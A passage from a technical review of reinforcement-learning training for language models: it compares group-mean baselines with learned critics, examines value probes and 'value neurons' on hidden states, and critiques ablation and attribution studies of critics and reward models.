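| Reasoning Gym | Better | Better |
| CodeIO | Better | About equal |
| MiniF2F (formal proofs) | Better | Better |
| Sudoku | Better | Worse |

The Sudoku result is surprising because TETHER relies on the group mean early on, when the critic is least reliable. One weight for all positions may be too crude, since a nearly complete grid is much easier to judge than an empty one. Venkatraman and colleagues propose fitting a separate weight for each range of positions. The fitting criterion could also be at fault, because it minimises errors in predicting returns, but gradient noise also depends on the size of each token's gradient.

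### When a critic is worth the cost

In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the task affects the choice of baseline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with their own version of SAO, without value pretraining because SAO's pretrained critic is not public. In one set of runs, the model answered mathematics problems in a single response, and in the other it could also run Python code. A third method starts with groups of eight rollouts and switches permanently to single rollouts once the critic can distinguish correct responses from wrong ones.

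| Method | Mathematics, single response | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| Critic with single rollouts | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Groups first, then critic with single rollouts | 67.0 | 64.6 |

GRPO's final score was higher without the tool and the critic's was higher with it, though each gap was under two points on 90 test problems. The gaps were much larger early in training, when the critic runs trailed GRPO after 100 steps by 9.9 points without the tool and 6.0 with it. When the policy began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on one task and −5 on the other, so its advantage estimates were much noisier than those from a constant baseline.

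The hybrid method avoids this by first training the policy with GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group mean. With this target, the critic can't lower its loss by recognising prompt difficulty alone. After the switch, its target becomes the full reward again, so it then has to learn difficulty.

These results suggest that a group mean is a good default for short, single-response tasks, especially with small models and no pretrained critic. When prompts are similarly difficult, a batch average with one rollout per prompt can work as well. A critic is most useful when each prompt gets one rollout and the prompts vary widely in difficulty, or when an agent's attempt contains many decisions that deserve different credit. In large runs that already use groups, a critic can add a few points, but each update takes longer.

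The evidence for critics on agent tasks is still incomplete. Without a critic, FlashREINFORCE reached 98.3% on familiar tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, compared with a published 78.6% for GRPO. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a learned critic could assign credit better across an agent's turns, but none of these papers compares FlashREINFORCE with a pretrained critic on the same agent task.

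## Value probes and value heads on language model activations

A value probe is a small network that predicts reward from the hidden states of a frozen policy. The policy already computes these states to write its answer, so the probe doesn't need the large second network that a critic uses.

A linear probe and a critic's value head both multiply a hidden state $h_t$ by a learned vector $w$, but the layers underneath are trained differently. Critic training adjusts those layers to predict reward, so an accurate critic shows what such a network can learn. The layers under a probe were trained to generate text, so if the probe is accurate, the policy's activations already contain information about how the answer will turn out. Some methods train only part of the critic's network. *S3AC*, for example, freezes the attention layers and trains most of the rest.

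A probe trained on final outcomes has the ideal solution

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t) \mid h_t\big],$$

the average true value of all partial responses that produce the same hidden state. If two equally common prefixes with values of 0.9 and 0.3 looked identical to the probe, its best prediction for both would be 0.6. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, give the condition for an exact match: the probe's input must retain everything in the text that bears on the outcome. In practice small probes are more limited than this, since they can use only information that the hidden state holds in a simple form.

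### Predicting success before the answer

Value probes began as a test of whether a language model can predict which questions it can answer correctly. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a value head to make this prediction. Later, researchers tried linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), these probes beat chance on trivia but did less well on mathematics.

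At that point the policy has written nothing, so the probe can only estimate how hard the question is for this model, as a critic's first value does.

A lower Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities, does not necessarily mean that such a probe is better calibrated, because the score also depends on how often the model succeeds. For right-or-wrong outcomes, a probe that always outputs the model's average success rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.12 at 86%. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) probes models that may ask a teacher for help and reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The paper interprets the lower score as better calibration, but it could reflect the larger model's higher accuracy.

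### A small set of value coordinates

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for where the hidden state holds value information. They call each coordinate of the hidden state a neuron, and they report a small set of "value neurons" that predict expected reward and a set of "dopamine neurons" that respond to unexpected progress or mistakes. Both are named after brain cells with similar roles, and both are coordinates that a trained probe relies on.

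Their value probe has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and reads all the coordinates of one layer of the frozen model. It trains by temporal-difference learning, which minimises the squared change in its prediction from each token to the next, with the reward as the final target:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big)^2 + \big(R - V(s_T)\big)^2, \qquad \gamma = 1 - 10^{-5}.$$

Xu and colleagues prefer this loss to regression on the final reward because a regression probe could rely on fixed features of the question. But if the gradient flows through both predictions in each difference, the true values don't minimize the loss. Suppose the first step makes half of the responses certain to succeed and the other half certain to fail, and the reward arrives right after that step. The true values are 0.5 at the start and then 1 or 0. A probe that predicts 0.75 or 0.25 after the step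 has a lower loss, because two jumps of 0.25 give a total squared error of 0.125, while a single jump of 0.5 gives 0.25. Critics are usually trained with the later prediction as a fixed target, which avoids this problem. The main tests use only the starting prediction, which is still correct in this example.

To find the important coordinates, Xu and colleagues rank them by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe's hidden layer. They then remove the lowest-ranked coordinates and use AUC to measure how well the probe's starting value separates questions the model solves from those it fails. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC barely changed as they removed up to 99% of the coordinates. They say fewer than 1% are needed, although the highest pruning ratio they list keeps exactly 1%. The curves were similar for other models and for code and instruction-following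 tasks.

A flat curve shows that a few coordinates are enough, but the others may hold the same information. If many coordinates vary with question difficulty, a probe can lose most of them without predicting worse. Xu and colleagues argue that sparsity is plausible because the best prediction depends on a single number, the log-likelihood ratio between success and failure. But that number could also be spread across every coordinate, as a direction in the hidden state. Training a new probe on a random 1% of coordinates would help settle this, because a similar AUC would mean that the information is widespread.

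The choice of temporal-difference learning also matters less than it seems. At the starting position, the probe can use only question-level features. When applied instead to the last token of finished responses to Minerva problems, the probe had an AUC that stayed mostly above 0.8, but its input then depended on the whole solution.

The selected coordinates are fairly stable. Probes trained on the base Qwen2.5-7B model and on a version trained with verifiable rewards each kept about 36 coordinates at 99% pruning, and about 16 of these were the same, compared with less than one expected by chance. The property that leads probes to select the shared coordinates was therefore already present in the base model. It could be a representation of value, or something else that fine-tuned versions inherit, such as an unusual scale.

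### Removing the coordinates

Xu and colleagues set the selected coordinates to zero while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems. They did this to the top 1% of coordinates in one layer at a time. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of MATH500. The table compares the value coordinates with sets of the same size chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of the model's weights, or by Wanda, a pruning method that also considers the size of the activations.

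| Layer | Value coordinates | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The model clearly needs these coordinates to do mathematics, but not necessarily because they represent value. Language models have some coordinates with very large activations at almost every token, and later layers may depend on those activations. Setting such a coordinate to zero disrupts the whole computation, whatever information it carries.

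Xu and colleagues checked four known kinds of unusual coordinates and weights in layer 2. Ablating the most harmful kind, called rogue dimensions, lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. This is good evidence that, at least in layer 2, the probe did not merely rediscover one of those kinds. In layer 3, ablating Wanda's selection alone lowered the score by 27 points, so more of the damage there may come from coordinates with large activations. The paper lists this overlap as an unresolved confound, along with whether probes trained on different sampled responses would select the same coordinates. It also credits Nell Watson with an independent, pre-registered replication but doesn't describe the results.

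Replacing each coordinate with its average over many texts would be a more informative test than setting it to zero. It would remove the coordinate's information about the particular problem but keep the constant part that later layers use. If accuracy stayed high, most of the accuracy drop in the table would have come from losing the constant.

To test whether the effect is specific to reward, Xu and colleagues again removed the value coordinates in layer 2 and compared reasoning tasks with factual questions.

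| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Factual recall survived, so the model did not simply stop working. But the tasks also differ in length, which could explain why mathematics suffered more. If removing the coordinates added a 0.14% chance at each token of an error that makes the final answer wrong, it would halve accuracy on 500-token solutions but lower PopQA accuracy by only about 0.6 points with ten-token answers. Testing reasoning tasks with short answers, or recall tasks with long ones, would show whether the damage is specific to reasoning or due to length. The comparison also leaves out layer 5, where the damage to mathematics was far worse.

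### Simple features as rivals

Xu and colleagues also used the value coordinates to predict whether the model would be right before it answered. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the AUC was 0.67. It was 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state, 0.52 for the model's own stated confidence and 0.62 for question length.

| Model | MATH500, value coordinates | MATH500, question length | ARC, value coordinates | ARC, question length |
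|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Question length alone beat the value coordinates on both benchmarks for the smallest model and nearly matched them on MATH500 for Gemma. A fairer baseline would combine several simple features. The value coordinates' scores are also the best across up to 15 pruning ratios, which favours them slightly. The listed settings hold out 20% of the data, or 100 problems for MATH500. If the model solved 70 of them, an AUC of 0.69 would have a standard error of about 0.055, as large as the value coordinates' average lead over question length.

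Other studies find the same narrow margin with more careful baselines. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on two middle layers of Qwen3 models to predict whether a finished solution was correct. Its AUC was 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, while a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retracted its work, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Both leads were below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve predictions.

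Comparing answers to the same question fully controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each response to a synthetic logic question, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across questions, it predicted success with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. But on a new set of 1,164 questions, those probabilities and a few simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe.

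The probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. The standard error is about 5 points, so the scores reflected more than question difficulty. A language model fine-tuned on the same tokens did about as well, so much of this information was also available from the text. The result comes from one family of logic puzzles. On GSM8K, the model was right about 95% of the time, which left too few wrong answers to test whether the result holds there.

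Kirin also found two ways a probe can look better than it is. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer, but 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a visible answer. The second problem was that many responses on grade-school mathematics were labeled wrong only because they reached the length limit. Raising the limit from 224 to 448 tokens increased the measured share of correct answers from 60.6% to 94.2%, although the higher figure leaves out responses with no readable answer.

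### Finding the step where the value changes

A probe that tracks value within a response would be useful for credit assignment, and Xu and colleagues designed their dopamine probe for this purpose. They split each response into paragraphs, estimate the value at every boundary by sampling continuations, and train a small network to predict the change in value across each paragraph from the average hidden state of its tokens. They again find that a few coordinates are enough. In their examples, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error.

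The average accuracy is much lower than these examples suggest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28, averaged over all layers, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This includes only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, a threshold the researchers chose because it gave the highest correlation. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15. Large changes matter most for credit assignment, and the filter removes some sampling noise, but it also excludes most steps, which change the value far less than 0.3.

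The probe also rescales each coordinate by its mean and spread over the whole response, so its output at a paragraph depends partly on later text. A baseline in training must not use later text, and a system that scores paragraphs as soon as the model writes them would have to rescale differently.

The probe still improved answers at test time. The model wrote four candidate paragraphs at each point, and the system kept the one with the highest predicted change. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for keeping a random candidate and 67.3% for letting the model estimate which was right. The probe's result uses the best layer, so part of the gain may come from choosing that layer.

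Subhnil and colleagues set a harder test, which is to find the single step after which a failed solution can no longer recover. They sampled continuations along each wrong solution and defined the best reachable value at step $t$ as

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V(s_{t'}).$$

The solution is lost at the first step where $V_t^*$ falls to 0.1 or below without recovering. If the value dips to 0.05 but later returns to 0.4, the solution was not yet lost at the dip.

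These steps usually came late in a solution, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that predicts a late step from the solution's length alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the share of successful continuations did worse than the rule with each of five random seeds. For the smaller model, a probe trained to identify the failing step never beat the rule in ten runs. The test is demanding, partly because the definition uses later values, while a probe has access only to the text so far. The labels are also noisy. With eight continuations, a state whose true chance of success is 0.2 produces no successes 17% of the time. Even so, a probe that tracked value accurately should beat the length rule.

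Training a probe on final outcomes can even reverse the order of values. A solution past the point of no return has a true value of at most 0.1, while a wrong solution that could still recover has a value above 0.1. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on final correctness scored the lost solution higher 76% of the time. Both kinds of solution end in wrong answers and get the same label, so the labels give little direct signal for separating them. When Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states with sampled success rates, it scored the lost solution higher 40% of the time. A probe can therefore learn either ordering from these hidden states, but the two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

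### Information the model contains but may not use

A good probe shows that the activations contain value information, but not that the policy uses it when generating text. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it.

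The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing 16 features that only the probe relied on changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

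This experiment concerned truth rather than value, in a 9-billion-parameter model instructed to lie. It still applies to value probes, because the size of a probe's weights does not identify what the model depends on. Xu and colleagues intervened on the model, but they measured whether it still solved problems. A test of value would change the relevant coordinates slightly and see whether the model behaves as if its chances of success had changed, for example by checking its work more or abandoning an approach. Kirin tried to improve answers with methods that included pushing hidden states along probe directions, but none worked.

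### Splitting a critic's value by layer

With a critic, it is clear that the prediction has an effect, because the value at each token enters the advantage. What remains unknown is how the network produces it. A linear value head makes the last part of that computation easy to take apart. Each attention and feed-forward (MLP) block in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so the final hidden state is the token's embedding plus all those outputs:

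$$h_t = e_t + \sum_{\ell}\big(a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat V(s_t) = w^\top e_t + \sum_\ell \big(w^\top a_t^{(\ell)} + w^\top m_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Here $a_t^{(\ell)}$ and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $\ell$. The value is therefore a sum of one contribution from each block. The *reward-lens* library (Nadaf, 2026) uses this split for reward models, whose heads have the same form. It should carry over easily to critics, especially those that start as copies of a reward model.

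This example compares a made-up critic's value just before and just after the policy writes a wrong step. The critic has two coordinates, two layers and $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. Each layer's row combines its attention and MLP outputs.

| Part of the network | Output before | Contribution before | Output after | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.0 | −0.1 |
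| Layer 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2 | (1.2, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | (2.2, 0.6) | 0.8 | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The value falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and layer 2 accounts for the fall. At $\lambda = 0$, this change of −0.6 is the advantage that training assigns to the step, so the split shows which layers produce that advantage. It doesn't show which layer first represented the mistake. Layer 1 might have encoded the mistake in a direction that $w$ ignores, and layer 2 might only have converted that information into a lower value.

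Before applying the head, most models rescale the final hidden state by a factor that depends on the whole vector. The split is still exact if the factor is held at its actual value, but removing one block would change the factor and therefore every other contribution. TPPO's critic sums its outputs and passes the total through a sigmoid, so the split applies to the log-odds of success instead of the value. A critic with 101 outputs has no single vector $w$ for its value.

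### What reward-model tools have found

Nadaf applied the split to two 8-billion-parameter reward models. On almost every pair of preferred and rejected answers, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors. Nadaf then measured the effect of each block by activation patching. This method replaces a block's activations for the preferred answer with those from the rejected one, runs the rest of the network, and records how the score changes.

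Blocks with larger contributions did not tend to have larger patching effects. Across 64 blocks, the average rank correlation between the sizes of the two was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. On one pair, the last MLP block had the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but blocks like it had almost no effect when patched. The first MLP block had the largest patching effect, 30.31 points, nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on that kind of prompt.

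Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, since other paths can make up for a late block but nothing can replace an early one. Redundancy can't fully explain the last MLP block, because no later layer exists to compensate for it. That block more likely adds roughly the same amount to both answers' scores. The first block's very large effect is unsurprising, since changing it alters the input to every later layer and may push the network far outside its normal range. These correlations come from a single pair of answers for each of three qualities, so they show only that the measures can disagree badly.

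The practical lesson for critics is to compare contributions between two texts, as in the table above, and then confirm the result by intervening. This comparison is easier with a critic than with a reward model because a critic gives a value at every token. Researchers can therefore compare neighbouring positions in one response, which share all their earlier text, without a second answer.

A critic also permits a check that requires no access to its layers. Its prediction before a token should match the average of its predictions after each possible token, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

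$$\hat V(s) \approx \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat V(s, a),$$

where $\hat V(s, a)$ is its prediction once token $a$ has been added. With the tokens X and Y from the first section, a critic that predicted the right value after each token but 0.9 before the choice, instead of 0.7, would contradict itself. The policy usually gives most of its probability to a few tokens, so the check would take only a few extra passes. Passing it would not prove the critic accurate, since one that always outputs the same number passes too.

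### Value curves along a response

The simplest way to study a critic is to plot its value at each token and read the text where the value changes. *S3AC* shows two such plots from its pretrained 35-billion-parameter critic. In one, the policy works out a repeating sequence. The value rises when the policy lists the possible terms, which include the correct answer, 4/5, and again when it determines which term the question asks for. In the other, the policy computes a probability of 0.1622 and matches it to the closest multiple-choice option, 0.1614. The value jumps from well below zero to about zero, which corresponds to an even chance of success on this critic's scale from −1 to 1.

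In both traces, the value rises when the policy writes that it has found something. A critic that had learned to react to phrases such as "that matches option H" would produce the same curves. Testing the critic on a response that settles just as confidently on a wrong option, or comparing its values with the outcomes of continuations sampled from the same positions, would show whether it reacts to such phrases or estimates the chance of a correct answer.

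Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, plot value curves for a small critic network that predicts the reward from the hidden state of a single layer. The language model stays frozen, and another small network, the policy, chooses one sparse-autoencoder feature to amplify at each token. The critic works much like a value probe for the steered model, so we can learn little from its curves about critics that are themselves language models.

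On grade-school mathematics, the critic's value curves for right and wrong answers separated after about 200 tokens. When steering corrected a wrong answer, the value began to rise at about 400 tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the critic gave nearly the same values to answers that steering corrected and answers that it made wrong. Cho and colleagues call this a critic bottleneck and suggest giving the critic richer input. However, the critic may have had little to learn on MMLU, because most of the gain from steering came from fixing the answer format. Restricting the unsteered model to the four answer letters raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and steering reached 55.55%. The mathematics curves also mix easy and hard questions, so part of the separation may come from difficulty.

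There seems to be no circuit-level study of a language model critic among recent preprints. Such a study would identify the attention heads and MLP blocks that detect a mistake and lower the value, and confirm their role by changing them. The false claim about $\sin^2 x = 0$ in TPPO's tests would be a good place to start, because the critic's prediction rose slightly while the sampled value fell sharply. If some layers lowered the value and others cancelled the change, the critic detected the mistake but did not use it in its prediction. If no layer reacted, the critic had not learned to recognise the mistake.
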